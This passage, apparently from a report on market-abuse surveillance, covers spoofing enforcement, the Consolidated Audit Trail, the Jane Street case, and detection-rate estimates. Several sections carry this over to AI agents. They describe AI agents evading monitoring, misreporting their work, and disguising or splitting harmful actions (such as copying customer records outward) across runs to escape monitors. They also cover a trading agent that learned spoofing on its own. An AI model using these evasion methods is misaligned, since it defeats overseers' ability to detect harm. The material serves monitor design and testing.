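The traders followed the usual spoofing pattern, but the details varied. In September 2011, a trader who wanted to buy 50 Treasury futures entered one sell order for 3,000 and cancelled it a third of a second later. In March 2014, a trader who wanted to sell two silver futures entered at least ten buy orders. An alert that required several orders would miss the first case, and one that required a single very large order would miss the second. The CFTC doesn't suggest that the traders chose these variations to avoid alerts.

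The bank's traders had little reason to adapt to avoid detection. Until 2014, its surveillance could not effectively identify spoofing. A newer system then raised alerts, CME and the CFTC made enquiries, and one of the bank's own traders alleged misconduct, but the spoofing continued until 2016.

The traders also discussed the practice in writing. In February 2009 one of them told a salesperson in an electronic chat that a colleague was bidding up the price to sell. When it worked, the salesperson replied with approval. Such messages are valuable because they show intent, which investigators can only infer from order records. The CFTC's findings of fact describe no attempt to move these conversations to an unmonitored channel.

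The spoofing earned J.P. Morgan about $172 million and cost other traders about $312 million. In September 2020 the bank agreed to pay $920 million, the most the CFTC had ever imposed, according to the CFTC (2020). The bank's early answers had also misled the agency's investigators.

The Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million* lists the bank's improvements. The bank hired hundreds of compliance officers, revised its surveillance of trades and messages, and introduced independent checks on alerts, including those that reviewers had not escalated. These checks could reveal reviewers who accept poor explanations, but they could not reveal the bank's separate failure to monitor billions of orders, which became known only in 2021.

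### A manipulator trained against its detectors

Enforcement records cover only manipulators who were caught, so they probably make manipulation look cruder than it is. A simulation can show what a more careful manipulator might do.

In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman simulated a trader who buys a share, places large misleading buy orders to push up the price, and then sells. In half of the runs, the trader pushes the price down instead. They also simulated an honest market maker and trained a neural network to distinguish the two by their orders.

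A second network then learned to rewrite the manipulator's orders so that the detector would classify them as the market maker's. Wang and Wellman penalized this network for changing the orders too much, which was meant to preserve their effect on the price. They then retrained the detector on both the old and new orders, and repeated the process until they had three disguised versions. They tested each version on 2,048 sets of orders not used in training.

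To measure the benefit of manipulation, they also simulated a trader who followed the same plan for buying and selling but placed no misleading orders. This trader earned 324 units on average.

| Version | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining | Effect on the price | Profit above or below 324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | – | 100% | +87 |
| First disguise | 0.6% | 100% | 50% | +38 |
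| Second disguise | 0% | 100% | 30% | −14 |
| Third disguise | 0% | 100% | 22% | −21 |

Each new disguise escaped the existing detector almost completely, but it also moved the price less. By the second disguise, the manipulator earned no more than the trader who placed no misleading orders. (The two negative differences are small enough to be chance.)

Disguising the orders interfered with the manipulation. As the orders became smaller and more like a market maker's, they sent a weaker signal and were more likely to trade by accident. The original misleading orders never traded, while the third version had about 59 unintended trades for every 100 times the manipulator came to the market.

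The result may be too favourable to the detectors. The second network learned to resemble a market maker and stay close to the original orders, not to maximise profit. A manipulator trained directly for profit might keep more of it, and Wang and Wellman acknowledge that a cleverer disguise could work better. TradeGauntlet's search, for example, found patterns that benefited from misleading the market without triggering its written rules. The detectors also had to recognise only one kind of honest trader, whereas a real market has many.

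### When evasion costs more than it earns

These results suggest that a detector can succeed without catching every kind of manipulation if it makes the kinds it misses unprofitable. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) similarly models spoofing as a choice that depends on a trader's incentives.

Let G be the extra profit from undisguised manipulation and s the share of it that remains after disguise. Let q be the chance of being caught anyway, F the penalty and C the cost of developing the disguise. Manipulation is then worthwhile only if:

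s × G > q × F + C

Suppose G is £1 million, q is 5%, F is £5 million and C is £100,000. The right-hand side, qF + C, is then £350,000. If the disguise keeps 44% of the profit, as Wang and Wellman's first version did, the trader gains £440,000 and manipulation still pays. If a better detector forces the trader into a disguise that keeps only 20%, the gain falls to £200,000 and manipulation no longer pays, even though the chance of being caught is the same.

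Exchanges can also reduce the profit from spoofing by hiding part of the order book. In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (2018), Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman studied such an exchange. They designed spoofers that probed for the hidden information, and found that the effort and risk of probing exceeded the gains.

Stored records also make evasion riskier. A firm can run a new detector on old orders, so next year's detector may catch a trader who escapes this year's. Wang and Wellman's retrained detectors each caught every test example of the disguise that had defeated the previous detector.

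The argument is weaker when one success is enough. The spoofer in the earlier example made £16 each time and had to repeat the scheme thousands of times, so a small loss of effectiveness mattered. Someone stealing a password needs to succeed only once. Suppose disguise reduces each attempt's chance of success from 90% to 20%, and failed attempts go unnoticed. After ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The disguised thief needs more time but is almost as likely to succeed as with one undisguised attempt.

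Detection also fails when traders lose little by disguising their conduct. Spoofing works only if other traders see the orders, so making them less conspicuous weakens the scheme. An insider, however, profits when the news comes out, and a purchase that attracts no attention can be just as profitable as one that does. Similarly, an AI agent that misreports its work can write a false explanation as easily as a true one.

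### An agent that discovered spoofing

A trading agent may learn to manipulate a market even if its developer never intended it to. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) showed this in a simulated market of about 1,000 traders, ten of which predicted prices from the order book.

Byrd first wrote a spoofing program and trained neural networks to recognise its behaviour from sequences of 20 actions. Of the 2.6 million sequences in the data, 3.2% came from spoofing. The network Byrd chose used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. It made 37 mistakes on about 520,000 test sequences.

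Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with an agent that learned by trial and error. Its reward was its trading profit, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. The reward included no bonus for spoofing, but the agent learned to place buy orders, wait for the price to rise, sell its shares and cancel the orders. A version that could not place and cancel such orders learned to make a modest profit without spoofing.

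Byrd tried two ways of discouraging the unrestricted agent. Both used the recogniser's score, which runs from 0 (no sign of spoofing) to 1. The first reduced the reward for each profitable sale:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − score)

The second worked before each action. It added each possible next action to the agent's previous 19, scored the resulting sequences, and made the agent less likely to choose actions that produced high-scoring sequences.

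| Trader | Average score | Average daily profit | Average daily result for order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program with fixed rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Restricted learning agent | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learning agent | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Agent with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Agent with adjusted action choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

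(The unrestricted agent's score is an average over several order sizes, while its profit is for the largest size.)

Byrd concluded that the last two agents had learned to make a good profit without spoofing, but they may instead have learned a milder form of manipulation that the recogniser didn't detect. They earned about 40 times as much as the honest program, and the order-book traders lost about 50 times as much to them as to it. The experiment can't rule out milder manipulation, because Byrd used the same recogniser to discourage spoofing and to measure whether it had stopped. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only the behaviour that the recogniser detects.

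The reward formula may also have been too lenient. If a strategy earned $61,764 and had a score of 0.755, its adjusted reward would still be about $15,100, or 29 times the honest program's profit. The score would have to exceed 0.99 before honest trading became more rewarding. This calculation is rough because the score changes from one sale to the next, but it shows why a detector that is usually right may still fail to discourage very profitable conduct.

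### The danger of training against a detector

A larger penalty would discourage spoofing more, but it would also increase the reward for evading the detector. An agent can lower its detection score by behaving better or by finding misconduct that the detector misses. Training rewards both in the same way, so a low score after training is weak evidence of good behaviour.

A bank could create the same problem with human traders by telling them exactly which trades had raised alerts and cutting their bonuses for each alert. The number of alerts would fall, both because some traders would stop manipulating the market and because others would learn to do it without raising alerts.

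One safeguard is a second detector whose results aren't used in training or in setting pay. It should use different evidence, because a copy of the first would probably have the same blind spots. In Byrd's market, the order-book traders' losses would have been a useful second measure. Large losses don't prove manipulation, but they would have been a reason to examine the agents' behavior.

### Secret thresholds, varied rules and retraining

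Firms usually keep their exact thresholds secret, which makes it harder for traders to stay just below them. But traders can work out a threshold from which trades prompt questions. If it could have any of 1,000 values and every breach led to an immediate question, about ten well-chosen trades would reveal it. A firm can make this harder by delaying its questions and by also asking about some trades that raised no alert. Secrecy helps less against a firm's own staff, who may learn the thresholds from colleagues in compliance. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the thresholds are sensible.

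A firm could also vary its thresholds. The layering alert requires cancelled orders to total at least k times normal depth. If k is always 3, a spoofer who uses 2.5 times normal depth will never trigger it. If the firm instead sets k at 2, 3 or 4 at random each day, the spoofer has a two in three chance of avoiding an alert on any one day, but only a 1.7% chance of avoiding one for ten days in a row. However, the innocent market maker from the earlier example, whose orders totalled about 2.1 times normal depth, will also trigger alerts on a third of days. Random settings also make alert counts harder to compare from day to day, so the firm needs to record which setting applied.

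Retraining a detector can close gaps that no change of threshold would fix, but it requires examples of the new conduct. Wang and Wellman's detectors received thousands of correctly labelled examples after each round, whereas a real firm may have none until a complaint, an exchange's enquiry or a random review reveals one.

The firm should add new examples to the detector's training data and keep the old ones. A detector retrained only on the latest disguise might no longer detect the original scheme, which costs less to carry out and is more profitable. The firm should also test each new version on honest traders who resemble the new examples, since a detector trained to catch imitation market makers may start flagging real ones.

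### Testing and updating an agent monitor

AI models have sometimes acted to avoid monitoring, so developers need to test their monitors on disguised misconduct as well as the obvious kind.

Developers can adapt Wang and Wellman's method to test monitors for AI agents. They start with examples of an agent doing something harmful in a test environment. People, or another AI model, then revise the agent's actions and explanations until the monitor no longer flags them. Finally, the developers run the disguised version to see whether it still does the harm, because a monitor may miss many attempts that would have failed anyway.

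| Result for 100 examples | Monitor X | Monitor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised examples caught | 98 | 92 |
| Disguised examples missed | 60 | 50 |
| Disguised examples missed that still did the harm | 45 | 10 |

Monitor X would score better on an ordinary seeded test, but to evade monitor Y the agent has to disguise its attack in ways that usually make the attack fail. If the harm is permanent, ten successful attacks may still be too many, and the developer should add a gate.

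The test should also reflect what happens after an alert. Suppose each disguised attempt has a 5% chance of escaping the monitor. If alerts have no consequences and the agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one escapes is 40%. If the first alert stops the agent, the chance that it does harm before the monitor catches it is about 5%. The monitor is therefore much more useful to a developer who pauses agents promptly.

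Changes of wording deserve their own test because they are so easy to make. Advani's preliminary test suggested that a confident style alone can change a verdict. A developer can rewrite an agent's explanations in several ways, leave its actions unchanged and count how often the monitor's verdict changes. If the verdict changes often, the monitor should rely more on records of what the agent did.

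When the developer updates the monitor, it should keep some disguised examples out of the training data for testing, because a monitor may detect the examples it has seen without detecting other uses of the same method. If the agent was trained using the monitor's verdicts, the developer needs a separate monitor to evaluate the trained agent.

Even if the monitor hasn't changed, the developer should repeat the search for disguises that defeat it with each new agent before relying on the detection rate measured with an older one. The disguises that worked for the older agent may no longer be the most effective, and a more capable agent may lose less by disguising its actions.

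## Who can see a pattern spread over many accounts and markets?

Most of the alerts described so far cover one account at a time, so a trader can avoid them by using several accounts. Suppose a spoofer has accounts at three brokers and trades the same share on two exchanges, North and South. Normal depth is again 1,500 shares.

| Account | Broker | Exchange | What the account did |
|---|---|---|---|
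| E | First | North | Entered a buy order for 3,000 shares at 10:30:00 and cancelled it at 10:30:12 |
| F | Second | North | Entered two buy orders for 1,500 shares each at 10:30:02 and cancelled both at 10:30:12 |
| G | Third | South | Sold 1,000 shares at 10:30:09 |

The layering alert triggers only when the same account has both a sale and cancelled buy orders. Accounts E and F sold nothing and G cancelled nothing, so the alert would miss all three at any threshold. Combined, their records show three buy orders totalling 6,000 shares (4 times normal depth), cancelled three seconds after a sale. These would trigger the alert at its original thresholds of three orders, 3 times normal depth and ten seconds.

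Each broker sees only one of the accounts, so North sees the cancelled orders and South sees the sale. An organisation that had all the orders would still need to know that one person controls the three accounts. It could not just look for accounts that acted at about the same time, because 1,000 active accounts form about 166 million groups of three, and many would match by chance.

Even a single bank may struggle to combine its own records. Andrew Adams of the Royal Bank of Canada said in Risk.net's *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* that most surveillance systems "were built instrument-by-instrument, desk-by-desk, venue by venue".

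### How the Consolidated Audit Trail joins orders

The Flash Crash of May 2010 showed how hard it was for US regulators to reconstruct trading across many exchanges. SEC and CFTC staff took almost five months to publish their main report on an event that lasted less than an hour. About three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of all orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It adopted the requirement, Rule 613, in July 2012 and approved a detailed plan on 15 November 2016.

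The rule covers each order's creation, routing, changes, cancellation and any resulting trade, according to an SEC notice republished by Bureauify. At each step, the broker or exchange reports what happened, when, and to which order.

Suppose account E's order goes from the first broker to North. The broker reports that it received the order and sent it on under a reference number. North reports receiving an order under the same number. The central system matches the two reports and gives the whole chain one order code. Brokers separately report which customer is behind each account, using a code derived from the customer's tax number. This customer code is the same at every broker, so a regulator can see that E, F and G have the same owner.

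The customer code won't link the accounts if the spoofer borrows a friend's. Investigators then have to look for accounts whose trades fit together more often than chance would produce. If the trades of two unrelated accounts fit together by chance on one trading day in 100, that would happen two or three times a year. Forty times in a month would be very hard to explain as coincidence.

CAT also covers only shares and options, not futures. It would not have recorded the E-mini futures orders that Navinder Sarao's program placed on the day of the Flash Crash, even though that crash was a major reason for building CAT.

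### Disputes over cost, privacy and control

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, the highest estimate of CAT's cost was about $55 million a year, according to testimony by the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins (2026). The brokers' trade group SIFMA complains of "significant cost overruns" in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade association challenged the SEC's 2023 funding plan, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in July 2025. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the court objected mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that splits the CAT fee for each trade equally among the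 buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or other self-regulatory body.

The privacy objection to CAT is that it lets the government follow the trading of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. In February 2025 the SEC exempted firms from reporting personally identifiable information to CAT, as WatersTechnology's *The CAT declawed as Citadel’s case reaches end game* describes. The coded identifiers remained, so regulators could still link a customer's accounts but would have to ask a broker for the name. This seems a sensible compromise, because surveillance software has to link accounts that have the same owner long before anyone needs to know who the owner is.

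Some of the savings affect the links. CAT used to produce provisional order codes every day, before firms had corrected their reporting errors. Under a change approved in March 2026, it produces them only when a regulator asks, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC OKs Cheaper Overhaul for Stock Trade Tracking System* (2026). This reduces computing, but a regulator who needs the codes quickly now has to know which day to ask about.

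In February 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) raised the possibility of more limited surveillance. In April the SEC (2026) asked the public whether its audit trails should change in response to concerns about civil liberties, privacy, cost and cybersecurity.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over CAT, which 29 exchanges and associations now run jointly. Under the proposal, the SEC would own and operate the system, Congress would fund it, and brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as now, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Newsroom America reports that the SEC would also rescind Rule 613. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the existing arrangement continues until the SEC adopts a final rule.

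SIFMA (2026) supports the proposal. FINRA, Citadel and several exchanges had already backed funding by Congress, and Nasdaq and Cboe also asked for equal access to the data, according to Legis1. Public funding would end the argument over how to divide the cost, but surveillance would depend on an annual budget that Congress could cut.

The proposal would also require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, or within a second for clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports. Firms would have to check the clocks before the market opens and again during the day. Two clocks that meet the 50-millisecond standard can still differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so if one firm's timestamp for a cancellation is 60 milliseconds earlier than another firm's timestamp for a sale, the sale may have come first. Investigators could still recognise the pattern in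 accounts E, F and G, where the gaps are whole seconds, but they could not establish the exact sequence of events in a scheme between very fast algorithms.

### FINRA's work for other exchanges

Someone has to search a shared database to find patterns in it. US exchanges are legally required to police their own markets, but separate teams at each exchange would repeat much of the same work, and each team would start from only its own exchange's share of the trading. Most exchanges therefore hire FINRA to monitor trading across markets for them.

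FINRA also has its own duty to oversee its member firms wherever they trade, as Cook explains, so it can use one set of surveillance patterns for both purposes. In the example, FINRA could apply the layering alert to each customer instead of each account, and E, F and G together would trigger it.

In the Velocity Clearing case, twelve exchanges joined FINRA in the penalty, and none of them had to prove the whole pattern from its own order book.

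With this arrangement, a fault in one of FINRA's patterns could cause many exchanges to miss the same conduct at once. An exchange that keeps some surveillance of its own might still notice it.

### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

People can also disagree about what joined records show. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) and the US trading firm Jane Street have been in such a dispute since July 2025 over the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, and options whose value depends on it.

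This is an invented example of the kind of scheme SEBI alleges. In the morning, a firm buys $100 million of bank shares and futures, which pushes the index up. At the same time, it takes a much larger position in options that will pay if the index falls, which are cheap because the index has just risen. Later that day, the firm sells the shares and the index drops. It loses $1 million on the shares and makes $10 million on the options. A reviewer who saw only one set of trades would see either a loss on the shares, which is unlikely to prompt an alert, or a successful bet on the options.

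However, firms often hold shares and opposing options for legitimate reasons. For instance, if the options market implies a lower index than share prices do, a firm can profit by trading in both until the gap closes. The combined records of this trading can look much like records of manipulation.

SEBI's interim order of 3 July 2025 alleged that Jane Street had distorted the index on 18 days when options expired, between January 2023 and March 2025 (Kansal, 2025, *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*). SEBI examined the combined trading of four Jane Street companies. It alleged that the group had used an Indian company to get around restrictions on foreign investors (National Herald, *Jane Street manipulated markets through complex trades on expiry days*). SEBI barred the four companies from the market and ordered them to deposit 48.4 billion rupees, then about $570 million, which it considered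 unlawful gains. Jane Street had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years (Fortune, 2025).

Jane Street deposited the money and SEBI lifted the ban, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. It denies manipulation, and its lawyer told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that shares in the index had risen when the firm sold (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). A few such cases would prove little, because other people's trades also move prices. But if shares rose as the firm sold on most of the 18 days, that would seriously weaken SEBI's case.

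Jane Street also argues that the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) and SEBI's own surveillance department both examined its trading from January 2023 to April 2024 and found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). The two bodies finished their reports in November and December 2024. SEBI then set up a new team from several departments, after a complaint that Jane Street has asked to see.

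SEBI's case centres on 17 January 2024, which falls within the period of the earlier reviews. If Jane Street describes those reports correctly, the first reviewers examined the right dates but did not identify the alleged scheme. The published accounts don't show whether they analysed the share and option trades separately, or analysed them together and judged them innocent.

The tribunal has not yet considered whether Jane Street manipulated the index, because the current appeal is about access to documents. Jane Street wants order logs that include the other parties to its trades. SEBI replies that these are irrelevant because it has not alleged collusion. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI's lawyer called the requests "absurd" and said that the regulator had already supplied 10 gigabytes of data, while Jane Street had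 still not replied to the interim order. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents on 21 October 2026. SEBI says it is still investigating, so its allegations remain provisional.

SEBI has since alleged a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In September 2026 it accused two related firms of taking turns trading futures in thinly traded shares, which moved prices and made their options orders profitable, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). Detecting that pattern requires linking the two firms to each other and their futures trades to their options orders.

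### Three agent runs that look harmless

AI agents can also divide up a prohibited task, either on their own or because a person arranged it. Suppose an employee uses three of a company's agents on the same morning.

| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reporting agent | Copies 5,000 customer records to a shared folder |
| 9:20 | File agent | Compresses the folder's contents into a file called "slides" |
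| 9:45 | Email agent | Sends "slides" to an address outside the company |

A monitor that reads one trajectory at a time might reasonably clear all three. Reporting agents often copy records, and the email agent's trajectory contains no sign that the file holds customer data. A better AI model might not help, because the evidence is in the other two trajectories.

Splitting activity across many runs can also hide its volume. If each of 200 runs tries three passwords on one account, each run looks like a user who has forgotten the password, but together they make 600 guesses. In a test where about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board, a single trajectory could show only one agent's part.

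### What an audit trail for agents would need

To connect the three runs, someone needs much the same information that CAT collects about orders.

| Requirement | In CAT | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifiers | A code for each account and each order | A code for each agent and each run, which follows the run into other companies' tools |
| A responsible party | A customer code that is the same at every broker | A code for the person or company that started the run, copied to any agent it starts |
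| A shared format | One set of reporting rules | The same fields for models, tools and data, whoever made the agent |
| Synchronised clocks | Within 50 milliseconds for most events, under the 2026 proposal | Probably within a second, if each record also names the run or message that prompted the action |
| A right to join the records | The SEC, FINRA and the exchanges | The security team within one company, but no obvious body across companies |

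Each record should identify both the agent and the customer, because thousands of customers may use the same agent and one customer may use many agents. It should also include the versions of the agent's model and instructions, since a developer may change either without changing the agent's name. The software that runs the agent should attach this information, because an agent that records its own can make mistakes or falsify it.

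The shared format also has to identify data consistently. In the example, the file agent gave the customer records a new name, so a search for the original folder would not find the email. Each record needs to identify the item an action used and the item it produced.

Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI and Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations propose a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed (*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Tech Policy Press, July 2026). They also propose deciding from the start who may see the records and how long companies keep them. RAND's guide *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists more than a dozen commercial monitoring products. Without a common format, a company that used several of them might have to translate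 between their records before it could combine them.

Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the data are spread among organisations that do not share them. The developer of the model may have the agent's reasoning, the company using the agent may know who started the run, and a supplier may have the only reliable record of what its tool did. Their article doesn't say who should have the right to combine this information. The SEC could order financial firms to report, but getting from the rule to an approved plan still took more than four years. A voluntary format for agents might spread faster, but the companies with the most to hide could decline to use it.

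### What joined records would cost

Srikumar and Nguyen warn that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank that uses agents to check new clients. They recommend logging more selectively and monitoring riskier agents more heavily.

Reading the records may cost more than storing them. If a full record averages 20 kilobytes per action, the company whose agents carry out 10 million actions a day produces 200 gigabytes a day, or 73 terabytes a year. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing a year of records would cost about $1,500 a month. But 20 kilobytes of text is roughly 5,000 tokens, so an AI model that read everything would process 50 billion tokens a day, which would cost $50,000 a day at $1 per million tokens.

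The company could instead keep a short record of every action, with just the codes, the time, the tool and the data used. An ordinary database program could search these records for runs that share a file or user, and an AI model would read the full trajectories only for groups that looked suspicious. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic took a similar approach with its classifiers for policy violations, cutting the extra computing from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and analysing only the risky part in depth.

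Random sampling would also save money, but it is a poor way to find coordination. Srikumar and Nguyen cite network security, where companies may log only one data packet in 1,000. If the company kept a random 10% of its agents' runs, it would capture all three parts of the customer-data scheme only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If it instead chose 10% of users at random and kept every run they started, it would capture all three parts 10% of the time.

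Joining records also produces false positives. Developers often have one agent divide a job among several others, and those agents will naturally share files and messages. If each record names the run that started it, the monitor can separate a declared team from agents with no obvious reason to work together. A declared team can still misbehave, so the monitor should read the team's trajectories together rather than ignore them.

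The loss of privacy is harder to measure. An agent's records may contain medical questions, legal documents and private messages, which reveal much more about a person than an order for 700 shares does. Coded identifiers like CAT's could be a partial solution. The monitor would see a code, and only the company that deals with the user could match it to a name. The code has to be well designed. There are only a billion possible nine-digit tax numbers, so if a public formula turned them into codes, anyone could run every number through it and list all the matches. Adding a secret key to the formula prevents this, as long as the key doesn't leak.

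A joined record is also an attractive target for thieves, particularly if the trajectories contain passwords that tools returned. Companies can remove passwords before storing a record, keep full trajectories in separate places and put only the short records in the shared system. They should also ensure that no monitored agent can read or edit that system. An agent with access could learn which combinations of actions raise alerts, or delete the one record that connects its run to the others.

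## How much prohibited conduct does surveillance catch?

Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because nobody has a complete list of prohibited conduct. Alerts, reports and prosecutions cover only conduct that somebody detected. A regulator that prosecutes 40 manipulators may have caught 40 out of 50 or 40 out of 5,000.

Economists' estimates suggest that North American authorities prosecute about one in 300 cases of one kind of market abuse, and that US authorities prosecute about one in seven cases of another.

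### Manipulated closing prices

*Stock Price Manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2012) examines traders who buy heavily in the last minutes of the day to push up a share's closing price. A fund manager might do this at the end of a quarter because a fund's reported performance often depends on closing prices, and the manager's pay may depend on that performance.

The share of closing prices that lead to a prosecution is the violation rate multiplied by the detection rate. That share was 0.004% in the US and Canadian data. This could mean traders manipulated 0.01% of closing prices and the authorities caught 40% of them, or that traders manipulated 1% and the authorities caught 0.4%.

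Comerton-Forde and Putniņš used detection-controlled estimation to separate the two rates. This method relies on factors that affect only one of the rates. For example, if a share's price falls back sharply the morning after a trader manipulates its closing price, the fall may attract a regulator's attention, but it can't have influenced the trader's earlier decision to manipulate the price.

The researchers illustrate the method with 100 imaginary people, half with a high IQ and half with a low one. Each half contains ten manipulators, who are also the only people in that half willing to take big risks. The authorities catch nine of the low-IQ manipulators and one of the high-IQ ones. Counting only those caught gives ten manipulators, half the true number. But an analyst could notice that nine of the ten risk-takers in the low-IQ half were caught manipulating. Since the high-IQ half also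 has ten risk-takers, the analyst infers that it has about nine manipulators too, and raises the total to 18.

This works only if IQ affects the chance of being caught but not the decision to manipulate, and willingness to take risks affects the decision but not the chance of being caught. It also works well only because the authorities caught nearly every manipulator in the low-IQ half. If they had caught five of the ten, the same reasoning would have given a total of ten. The real model estimates both rates at once from many factors. It assumes a particular mathematical curve for how each factor changes the probabilities, and the estimated level of manipulation depends partly on that assumption.

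Comerton-Forde and Putniņš compared 184 prosecuted instances of closing price manipulation from 1998 to 2005 with about 1.25 million other closing prices. They estimated that traders had manipulated about 1.1% of closing prices, and that the authorities missed or did not prosecute 308 to 326 instances for every one they prosecuted.

The 184 instances came from only eight legal cases. The researchers tested the model by leaving out one case at a time and checking whether the model could recognise it. The model gave a prosecuted instance a higher score than an ordinary closing price about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that it recognises the kind of manipulation that leads to prosecution, but it doesn't confirm the 1.1% figure, because nobody knows how many of the other 1.25 million prices traders had manipulated.

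The model also treats detection and prosecution as a single step. Regulators told the researchers that they often detect manipulation but can't prove intent, and sometimes just warn the trader. Surveillance could therefore catch far more than one in 300 cases of manipulation.

### Insider dealing before takeovers and earnings

*How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* (Patel and Putniņš, 2021) applied the same method to US insider trading from 1996 to 2016. It used 453 hand-collected prosecuted cases to estimate the two rates separately for takeovers and quarterly earnings announcements. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

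| | Takeovers | Earnings announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecuted cases | 365 | 88 |
| Share of announcements with insider trading | 19.8% (16.2 to 22.8%) | 5.1% (3.1 to 8.9%) |
| Chance that the authorities detect and prosecute it | 13.8% (12.0 to 15.8%) | 14.3% (11.1 to 16.6%) |

The intervals account for chance variation in the data but not for errors in the model. A simple check suggests that the real uncertainty is larger. The authorities prosecuted insider trading in 365 of 6,712 takeovers, or 5.4%. If it occurred in 19.8% of takeovers, they caught about 27% of it, twice the model's figure of 13.8%. The gap may be partly because the model's figure is an average over all takeovers, including many where insider trading was unlikely. Patel and Putniņš consider the model's predictions close to the actual prosecution rate. The match is close enough to show that most insider trading escapes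 prosecution, but not to determine whether the authorities catch one case in seven or one in four.

Detection was more likely when trading volume was unusually high just before the announcement. So the employee in the earlier example who bought 500 shares would probably have been less likely to be caught than someone who bought 500,000.

In 2010 the SEC began paying rewards to people who reported violations. Patel and Putniņš estimate that this roughly tripled the chance of detecting insider trading before earnings announcements, and that the share of these announcements with insider trading fell from over 10% to below 5%. Their model accounts for changes in the SEC's budget during these years, but it can't account for everything else that changed after the financial crisis.

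The roughly 40-fold gap between one in seven and one in 300 may overstate how much better regulators are at catching insiders than manipulators. The manipulation study counts each share on each day separately, so one trader can account for dozens of instances. Investigators of insider dealing can also work back from a public announcement, whereas manipulation of a closing price may look like ordinary busy trading at the end of the day.

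### The FCA's market cleanliness statistic

The FCA publishes a simpler indicator each year, the market cleanliness statistic, which is the percentage of UK takeover announcements that follow an abnormal rise in the target's share price. *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology* (Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues, 2024) explains the current version.

For each takeover, the FCA measures the target's share return over the 48 hours before the announcement, minus its normal return. It ranks this against the same share's 48-hour returns over an earlier 60 trading days, then does the same for 500 other randomly chosen shares. The rise counts as abnormal if the target's rank is in the top 10% of all these ranks. If the whole market has just jumped, many shares will rank high against their own histories, so the target needs an even higher rank to count.

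Even in a perfectly clean market, about 10% of targets would be in the top 10% by chance. The 2025 figure was 41.1%, according to the FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26*. If x is the share of takeovers with a real early rise, and the test catches all of them, then x + 0.1 × (1 − x) = 0.411, so x is about 35%.

That 35% isn't all insider dealing. Between April 2024 and May 2025, journalists reported 42 of 110 UK deals before the companies announced them, according to City AM's *FCA ‘concerned’ over number of takeovers leaked to press*. Whoever leaked a deal may have broken the law, but people who buy shares after reading the article usually haven't. The statistic can also miss insiders who trade more than 48 hours early, or in amounts too small to move the price.

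The table combines figures from the FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* and Global Relay's *FCA work in review* (2024) with the latest figure.

| Year | Old method | Current method |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | |
| 2019 | 18% | |
| 2020 | 22% | |
| 2021 | 8% | |
| 2022 | 25% | 35.3% |
| 2023 | | 30.3% |
| 2024 | | 37.8% |
| 2025 | | 41.1% |

The 2022 figure rose by ten percentage points when the method changed, mainly because the current method includes price moves on the day of the announcement. Much of the year-to-year movement may be chance. Rahimi and colleagues had about 260 usable takeovers over four years, or about 65 a year. With a sample that small, a result of 41% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the rise from 2024 to 2025 is weak evidence that anything changed.

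A large change that lasts for several years is more informative. The statistic fell from about 30% to 15% between 2010 and 2013. *Why has the FCA’s market cleanliness statistic for takeover announcements decreased since 2009?* (Goldman et al., 2014) ruled out several technical explanations and noted that enforcement had increased at the same time. This supports the view that the market had become cleaner. But the statistic doesn't measure recall, because it doesn't record which early price rises led to an alert.

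The FCA also looks for unusual trading volume before all kinds of price-sensitive news. In 2025, it found unusual volume before 154 of 1,898 announcements (8.1%).

### Does more surveillance mean less abuse?

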